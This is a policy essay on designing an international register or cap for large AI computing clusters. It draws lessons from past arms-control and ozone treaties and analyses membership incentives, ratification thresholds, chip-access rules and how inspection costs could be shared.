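The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. This rule was meant to secure India's participation, but it gave India a veto over the treaty's entry into force. India objected strongly to the rule and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

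At the time of a joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 187 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect. Of the other nine, North Korea, India and Pakistan have never signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

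The United States had signed on the first day, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and only 48 senators voted in favour, with 51 against. According to the Arms Control Association, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek another vote "immediately and aggressively" but never did. Some other states have linked their decision to the American one, so a government that does not want to be bound can wait for the United States to ratify without having to defend its own reasons.

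The rule would be hard to meet even if no state used it tactically. If each of the 44 named states independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent. With eight named states it would be 66 percent, and with two it would be 90 percent. Real decisions are not independent, and the links between them could make ratification by every state more or less likely. In this case they seem to have made it less likely.

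States that have ratified the treaty can call conferences to examine the obstacles to its entry into force and urge the rest to join, but they cannot waive the rule or lower the number of ratifications it requires. The organisation preparing to run the treaty still considered bringing it into force a central priority in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026).

The treaty has done some good even though it is not in force. In the two decades after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, and none of them had signed. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected the North Korean explosions. But no one can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Sensors can do a great deal to detect underground explosions without access to the site, but they would be less useful for a register of AI chips,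 which inspectors have to see.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

In the 1980s, a few rich countries produced most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made those countries cut first. If poorer countries had stayed out, their growth could have undone the cuts. China and India in particular expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators.

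The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person ten extra years to meet its limits. Article 4 penalized countries that did not join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990, and later rules banned exports of CFCs to them and imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country could avoid these bans without joining if it showed that it obeyed the same limits.

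China and India still held out because switching to other chemicals would cost money. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, in which rich countries pay the extra cost of the switch for poorer ones. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. Negotiators had China and India in mind for the extra money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority in both groups.

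Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal, and it now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. It could start quickly because it needed only 11 ratifications. The ratifying states had to account for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, but no particular country had to be among them. The protocol entered into force on January 1, 1989, less than 16 months after the signing.

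The trade ban's contribution to this success is hard to determine. China and India had large home markets and bargained mainly over money, so the fund probably mattered more to them than the ban. South Korea depended on exporting manufactured goods to members, so it had more to fear from the ban. All three also benefited from new substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and refrigerators work just as well with other gases. Without affordable substitutes, the fund would have needed much more money and the ban would have met more resistance.

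Even universal membership did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could detect and trace the gas because it escapes into air that anyone can sample. An undeclared AI cluster gives off heat, but it leaves no similar trace in the air of distant countries.

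### The battleship ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for a cap that writes one state's lead into law. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large fleets at a cost that alarmed their governments. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships, finished and unfinished, that each of the three should scrap. The treaty, signed in February 1922, limited the total displacement of the five signatories' capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

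| State | Tons to scrap in Hughes's proposal | Tons allowed by the treaty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | not covered | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | not covered | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The United States offered the largest cut, much of it in ships it had not finished building. Japan had to accept a permanently smaller fleet than the American one. Its naval staff wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they thought enough to defend Japanese waters, and considered 60 percent too little. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and knew Japan would settle for 60 percent.

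Japan received some compensation. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had proposed scrapping. More importantly, under Article XIX the United States could build no new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain none in Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, neither navy could easily use its larger fleet against Japan.

The Washington Naval Treaty held down the number of battleships for more than a decade. The signatories competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited total cruiser tonnage as well. It allowed Japan close to 70 percent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers considered this a humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi,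 who had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following year.

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Article XXIII required two years' notice and ended the treaty for all five states if one withdrew, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons.

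The ratio was one of several causes. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the military was gaining power over civilian governments. Some Japanese admirals thought the ratio was a good bargain, because without a limit the United States could have outbuilt Japan by much more than 5 to 3. They were probably right about American industry, but they lost the argument in Japan. A state that is behind can reject a ratio that serves its interests if the ratio also marks it as inferior. Any freeze that held China's computing capacity at about a seventh of America's would run this risk.

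The naval treaties had no inspectors. Each government reported its own ships, and the others could count the hulls but had trouble judging their weight. Japan announced its *Mogami* class of cruisers at 8,500 tons each and built them considerably heavier. Foreign analysts have much the same trouble at Horinger, where they count the buildings and guess at the chips inside.

### What carries over to AI clusters

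The NPT put its heaviest inspections on states without nuclear weapons, which stronger states could press to accept them. A facility treaty would put the heaviest inspections on the United States and China, which no one can press in the same way. The nuclear-armed states' voluntary offers to accept inspections are therefore a poor model. Those states were exempt and made the offers as a gesture to the states that had to be inspected, whereas American sites would be the main target of an AI treaty from the start. If anyone needed a gesture, it would be the American companies, and a government such as Norway's would offer them little by opening two small sites.

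The concessions West Germany and Japan won in the detailed rules are more useful. An American cloud company that fears for its secrets in 2026 has much the same complaint as a West German reactor builder in 1967. Agreed points of access and limits on inspectors' time could answer part of it. The square-root formula also shows how to reduce a very uneven inspection burden without exempting anyone. Colossus 2 has roughly 17 times Horinger's computing capacity, but under such a formula it would have only about four times as many inspection days.

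The Chemical Weapons Convention's formula would spread inspections even more evenly between countries. The United States, with 37 known sites of 100 megawatts or more, would receive fewer than five inspections a year, and China just over three. This would make the treaty easier to support in Washington but considerably weaker, since inspectors would need almost eight years to visit each American site once. A chemical plant may change little in that time, but an AI site will have replaced its chips, perhaps more than once.

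An AI treaty could also use lighter procedures for states with few chips, but the small quantities protocol is a warning that such procedures can delay notice of new facilities. Stargate UAE shows that a state can plan to go from almost nothing to one of the world's largest sites within two years. A state under lighter procedures would still have to report its construction plans, because an agency that waited for the first chips to arrive would learn of a frontier-scale site very late.

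The test ban is a strong argument against a long list of required states, but a short list would not remove the problem. Negotiators could have dropped North Korea from the 44 and still had a useful treaty, but they cannot drop the United States from an AI treaty. Requiring a share of world capacity, as in the ozone case, would also give the United States a veto. If the treaty needed states with two-thirds of the world's AI capacity, the United States, with 72 percent, could meet the condition alone, and other states could not meet it without the United States. China's share of about 10 percent would not affect whether the condition was met, though its participation would matter politically.

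In an AI treaty, the ozone treaty's trade ban and fund would work best for bringing in states other than the two leaders. Most would-be hosts need imported chips, as South Korea needed export markets, and many want help paying for computing capacity. Neither tool would have much effect on the United States, which designs most of the chips and has most of the money. Compensating states for a cap on AI would also be harder than compensating them for giving up CFCs, because there is no harmless substitute for a large cluster. States would not need a substitute if they only had to declare their clusters.

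The naval case is relevant mainly to a treaty that sets caps, because a treaty that only creates a register has no ratios for states to resent. The notice clause matters for both kinds of treaty. Two years' notice was reasonable when a battleship took three or four years to build. The largest AI sites can now be built and running in less than two years, so a state that gave the same notice could have a new site ready by the time it was free to use it.

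## Terms of entry that could bring unequal states in

Nobody can make a government join a treaty, so each government will ask whether it would be better off as a member. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements that no third party can enforce. Such an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning every member does better by staying than by leaving.

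### When a state gains by joining

A state gains by joining when

*B* − *C* > *F* − *P*

Here *B* is what the state gains as a member and *C* is the cost of its duties. *F* is what it would gain from the treaty anyway as an outsider, and *P* is any penalty for staying out.

*F* is the main obstacle to bringing states in. If the United States and China stopped training dangerous models, Norway would be safer whether or not it had joined, so it could free-ride, leaving the treaty's duties to others. A register of sites should encourage less free-riding than a ban, because members can keep the information from outsiders. But if only the United States and China may read the whole register, as in the MIRI draft, other members learn little more than outsiders do.

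Free-riding also makes large treaties harder to hold together than small ones. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), all countries are identical, and climate agreements that do not penalise outsiders are stable only with two or three members, however many countries there are. Each new member raises the effort the group agrees on, so a member saves more by leaving, and the others carry on without it.

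Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, finds a similar difference between two states and three or more. Two states that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain cooperation because each can threaten to stop if the other does. With three or more, the threat may fail because the remaining members would rather renegotiate than give up the treaty. This partly supports starting with the United States and China, but it also suggests their agreement might not gain members by itself.

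Nordhaus would expand the treaty's membership by making it a club that penalises outsiders. Members would charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. In his model, the United States would lose $10 billion a year by staying out if every other region had joined. Members would gain from collecting the tariff, so outsiders would have reason to believe they would impose it.

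Members would lose money by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, but they might do it anyway if they feared that clusters would move outside the treaty. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's trade ban was credible mainly because its members worried that production would shift to countries outside it.

### Three states with invented payoffs

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. They describe a treaty that requires states only to declare large sites, and each row assumes that the other states join. The main host resembles the United States, the aspiring host the United Arab Emirates, and the third state Senegal.

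| State | *B* | *C* | *F* | Joining (*B* − *C*) | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, chips refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main host | 20 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Aspiring host | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| State without clusters | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Without a penalty, only the main host joins. Its *F* is low because a register without its sites would be worth little. The aspiring host gains slightly more by joining because suppliers would trust it more, but the extra gain is smaller than the burden of its duties. The state without clusters gains 6 units whether or not it joins, because it benefits from calmer relations between the main hosts either way and cannot read the register.

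If chips are refused to outsiders, the aspiring host loses 10 units by staying out, so it joins. The state without clusters loses only 1 unit because it was buying few chips, and it still prefers to stay out. It would join if offered shared computing worth 2 units. It would also join if offered the right to read the register and it valued that right at more than 1 unit, but granting this right would make the main host's secrets less safe.

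Someone has to pay for the shared computing. The main host gains only 3 units from being in the treaty, so it could contribute 2 units for one such state but not 4 for two. The main hosts' contributions to a fund cannot exceed what they gain from the treaty.

None of these terms would persuade the main host to accept a cap. If a cap raised the host's burden from 12 units to 30, the host would join only if it valued the treaty at more than 35 units, compared with 20 without a cap. It would have to believe that AI was much more dangerous than it does now, and concessions to the Emirates or Senegal would not change that belief.

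### Which states could block entry into force

A treaty also needs a rule for when it takes effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the MIRI text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not specify how many states must ratify it first.

Suppose the treaty takes effect once states with more than *X* percent of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified it. A state can block it alone if all the others together have *X* percent or less. The table applies this rule to three splits of capacity between the United States, China and everyone else: the split Pilz and colleagues measured, what it would be if they undercounted China's share by 10 percentage points, and Epoch AI's newer split.

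| | 75 / 15 / 10 | 65 / 25 / 10 | 72 / 10 / 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States can block once *X* reaches | 25 | 35 | 28 |
| China can block once *X* reaches | 85 | 75 | 90 |
| All others together can block once *X* reaches | 90 | 90 | 82 |
| United States alone is enough while *X* is below | 75 | 65 | 72 |
| United States and China are enough while *X* is below | 90 | 90 | 82 |

On the first split, a threshold of 50 percent would let the United States block the treaty or bring it into force alone. China could not block the treaty until *X* reached 85, so with a moderate threshold, Beijing would know that the treaty could start without it.

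The second split shows how much an undercount of China's capacity could matter. At a threshold of 80 percent, China could not block the treaty if it had 15 percent of world capacity, because the other states would have 85 percent. If its true share were 25 percent, the others would have only 75 percent, and China would have a veto. An error this large is unlikely, since even the top of Epoch AI's smuggling range puts China at about 14 percent. But smaller errors would still matter if the threshold were close to the other states' combined share.

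Negotiators who wanted both main hosts, the United States and China, to have a veto might choose a threshold of 85 percent, which works on the first two splits. On the newer split, China could no longer block the treaty, and the two countries could no longer bring it into force by themselves, because together they would have only 82 percent.

No official shares would exist when the rule first applied, because states would not have to file their registers until 120 days after the treaty took effect. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on estimates beforehand. China might prefer a high estimate of its capacity if that gave it a veto, even though it has reasons to keep the true figure secret.

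A rule that counted only states would avoid the measurement problem, but it could be met without either main host. Sixty-five governments with no large sites could bring into force a treaty that required almost nothing of anyone. A simpler rule would require only the United States and China to ratify before the treaty took effect. This would give each a formal veto, but each already has one in practice, because if either country stayed out, the register would miss most of what the other wanted to know. To stop each from waiting for the other, they could exchange ratifications on the same day, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988 for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

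### Chips for members only

The MIRI draft's main inducement to join is access to chips. Under Article VI, the technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Parties would also need the body's permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, a technology from around 2011. A non-party could therefore have trouble buying chips for its phone and car factories too.

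*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges in its commentary that the penalty has a gap. Non-parties could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, though inspectors would monitor those chips. Members could forbid such rentals, or even cut non-parties off from AI models, but the draft does neither. Staying out would therefore do little harm to a state that only wants to use AI, but a great deal to one that wants to host large clusters.

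Chip companies would lose revenue from sales to non-parties, and their governments would lose some tax revenue. These losses might be small if nearly every state joined, but they would be larger at the start, when the treaty had few members and most potential customers were outside it.

Trade law could be another obstacle. Barrett thought the ozone treaty's sanctions clearly violated the non-discrimination principle in world trade rules, although no country had complained at the time. Governments often justify chip restrictions on national security grounds, which might make a chip embargo easier to defend. It would still look coercive to a state that did not share the main hosts' fears about AI.

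Article VI could have its largest effect on China. The technical body would normally approve the chip sales that American export controls now forbid, but the draft does not expressly require the United States to lift those controls. China would surely ask it to, since the promise of approved sales would otherwise be worth little. Many American officials would see lifting the controls as giving away their best advantage over China. In return, the United States would get inspectors who could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

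The terms for chipmaking equipment are much stricter. Even a state that had joined the treaty could buy it only if every member of the Executive Council agreed. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. China wants its own chip industry, so it would probably dislike this rule, although its seat on the Council would also let it block sales to others.

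A state might also join to get chips and then hide some of them. Barrett argues that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating without further enforcement, because the largest breach it has to deter is a member openly behaving like a non-member. The argument is good if others can see the breach, but a member with a hidden cluster could break the rules and keep its chip supply. Offering chips to attract members is therefore safe only if inspectors can account for the chips after delivery.

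### Lighter duties for states with few chips

Nordhaus's only exception to his rule of equal obligations is for countries below a certain income per person, which would take on full duties once they became middle-income. For AI clusters, computing capacity would be a better test than income. The Emirates are rich but had no working frontier-scale site in mid-2026, while a poorer country could host a very large one for a foreign company.

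A treaty could, for example, let a state with less than 10,000 H100e in total file one return a year instead of updating its register every 90 days. The state would host no resident inspectors, but it would still have to report imports of AI chips and plans for new sites. Once it passed 10,000 H100e, the full duties would apply.

This exemption would save small states some work but give the other members less information. Whether they could tolerate that depends on the treaty. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could break the MIRI draft's training limit in 1.2 days, so the exemption would be reckless under a ban. It would be a much smaller problem under a register intended to find frontier-scale sites.

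The main objection is that companies could exploit the exemption. A company that placed 9,000 H100e in each of twenty lightly supervised states would have 180,000 in total, almost as many as Google's Omaha site. The treaty could prevent this by applying full duties to any cluster, however small, whose owner had more than 10,000 H100e worldwide. A university in Nairobi would still qualify for the lighter rules.

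The MIRI draft varies its checks by cluster instead of by state, based on how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. Former frontier training sites would probably get the closest monitoring, which fits the risk better than treating every cluster in a country alike. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might weaken support if states thought the differences unfair.

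### Early declarations by the United States and China

The main hosts could make joining look less risky by declaring some of their own sites first. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start sharing the locations of large data centers now, well before any treaty. Other states could then see what a declaration looked like and whether it caused the harm they feared.

The United States would give up very little by disclosing only a list of its sites, because outsiders already know of at least 37 above 100 megawatts. For the same reason, the list would not impress China much. The United States could make a better offer by also disclosing which chips were in ten of those sites. It could offer the same details for the rest once China had made a similar disclosure.

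A government that went first would give away something it could trade later. A government could also choose only the sites that made it look most open. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary chip reporting could provide enough assurance for their agreement, since each of the two governments would assume the other was hiding chips. They are probably right about a ban, because a few hidden clusters could be enough to break it.

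Early declarations could still be useful for a register, because they would give negotiators better figures for the entry-into-force rule and let both sides practise counting chips before anything depended on the result. They would do less to attract other members, because states that were already free-riding would continue to do so.

### A fund or shared computing for poorer states

A fund could pay for a poorer state's paperwork, inspectors' visits and technical training at little cost. But governments that have made access to AI their main demand would probably also want computing capacity, which costs much more.

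Google's $9 billion site in Omaha gives a rough price for a shared site. It has about 1 percent of the world's capacity, enough to give each of a hundred states about 2,000 H100e. The price is more than fifty times the ozone treaty's first fund of $160 million, without adjusting for inflation. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and nobody added to the shared site, its share would fall to 0.3 percent after one year and 0.09 percent after two. Donors would have to keep paying for new capacity to prevent the offer from becoming a token one.

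The MIRI draft is vague about what states would receive for joining. Its staged plan mentions pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without building fully independent programmes. The website version invites voluntary contributions for purposes that include helping members use safe AI. A government deciding whether to sign could not rely on either provision, because neither specifies how much that government would receive or who would pay.

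Barrett doubts that payments alone can hold a treaty together. In his view, the ozone fund mostly changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. If the United States stopped contributing to an AI fund, poorer members would have no court that could make it pay.

Members could also keep fighting over how to divide the money. Nordhaus gives an example in which three countries share a gain of 300 units equally and decide by majority vote. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, so no division is stable. Writing a formula into the treaty, such as one based on population and income, would reduce this problem, although states would still fight over the formula.

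The best case for a fund is that it makes penalties fairer. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders. A country that sees little value in solving the problem is not free-riding, and punishing it for staying out would be hard to justify unless the members covered its costs of complying. If the main hosts want to refuse chips to Senegal, they should probably offer to pay for its compliance.

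Shared computing also raises a problem of control. If the chips were in Texas, the American government could cut off access during a dispute. American companies might worry about theft or diversion if the chips were in Senegal. Members could spread them over several countries, which would reduce the risk of a cutoff but add to the inspectors' work.

### Who pays for the inspectors

Under the MIRI draft, only members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would cover all of it. Under the website version, every party would pay, on a scale derived from the UN budget scale. On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 percent, which is the maximum, and China about 20 percent. A third possibility is to charge states according to the capacity they declare.

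The table shows how these rules would divide an illustrative inspection budget of $100 million. The UN row assumes that every UN member joins, and the last row assumes an equal split, though the MIRI draft leaves the split to the Council.

| Rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared capacity, split 75 / 15 / 10 | $75 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Declared capacity, split 65 / 25 / 10 | $65 million | $25 million | $10 million |
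| UN scale | $22 million | $20 million | $58 million |
| Council members only | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |

Under the UN scale, states other than the United States and China would pay 58 percent of the cost of inspections, even though most of the inspected sites are in those two countries. The poorest members would each pay the minimum share of 0.001 percent, or $1,000, while Germany and Japan would each pay several million dollars. The United States would pay less than a third as much under the UN scale as under a charge on capacity.

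China's preference between a capacity charge and the UN scale would depend on how much capacity it declared. It would pay less under the capacity charge if it declared 15 percent of the world's total, and more if it declared 25 percent. Nobody would hide chips in an illegal cluster to avoid the charge, because with 20 million H100e in the world it would come to only $5 a year for each one, and an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. The United States could pass the charge on to the clusters' owners, in which case Google would pay about $1 million a year for Omaha.

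A capacity charge is therefore the fairest of the three and easily affordable, but American politicians might still object to paying three-quarters of the bill for inspections of their own country. They would object more strongly if other states controlled the budget, as the website version proposes. Under that version, each party has one vote in the conference that adopts the budget, and the United States and China have only two of the 15 seats on an executive council that decides most matters by majority. The MIRI draft instead gives both countries a veto and other members almost no say.

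Members could instead weight votes by declared capacity, which would give the most influence to those who paid the most. The United States would then hold 75 percent of the votes, enough to win any majority vote alone and outvote China on every issue. Beijing would probably insist on its own veto, however much it paid.
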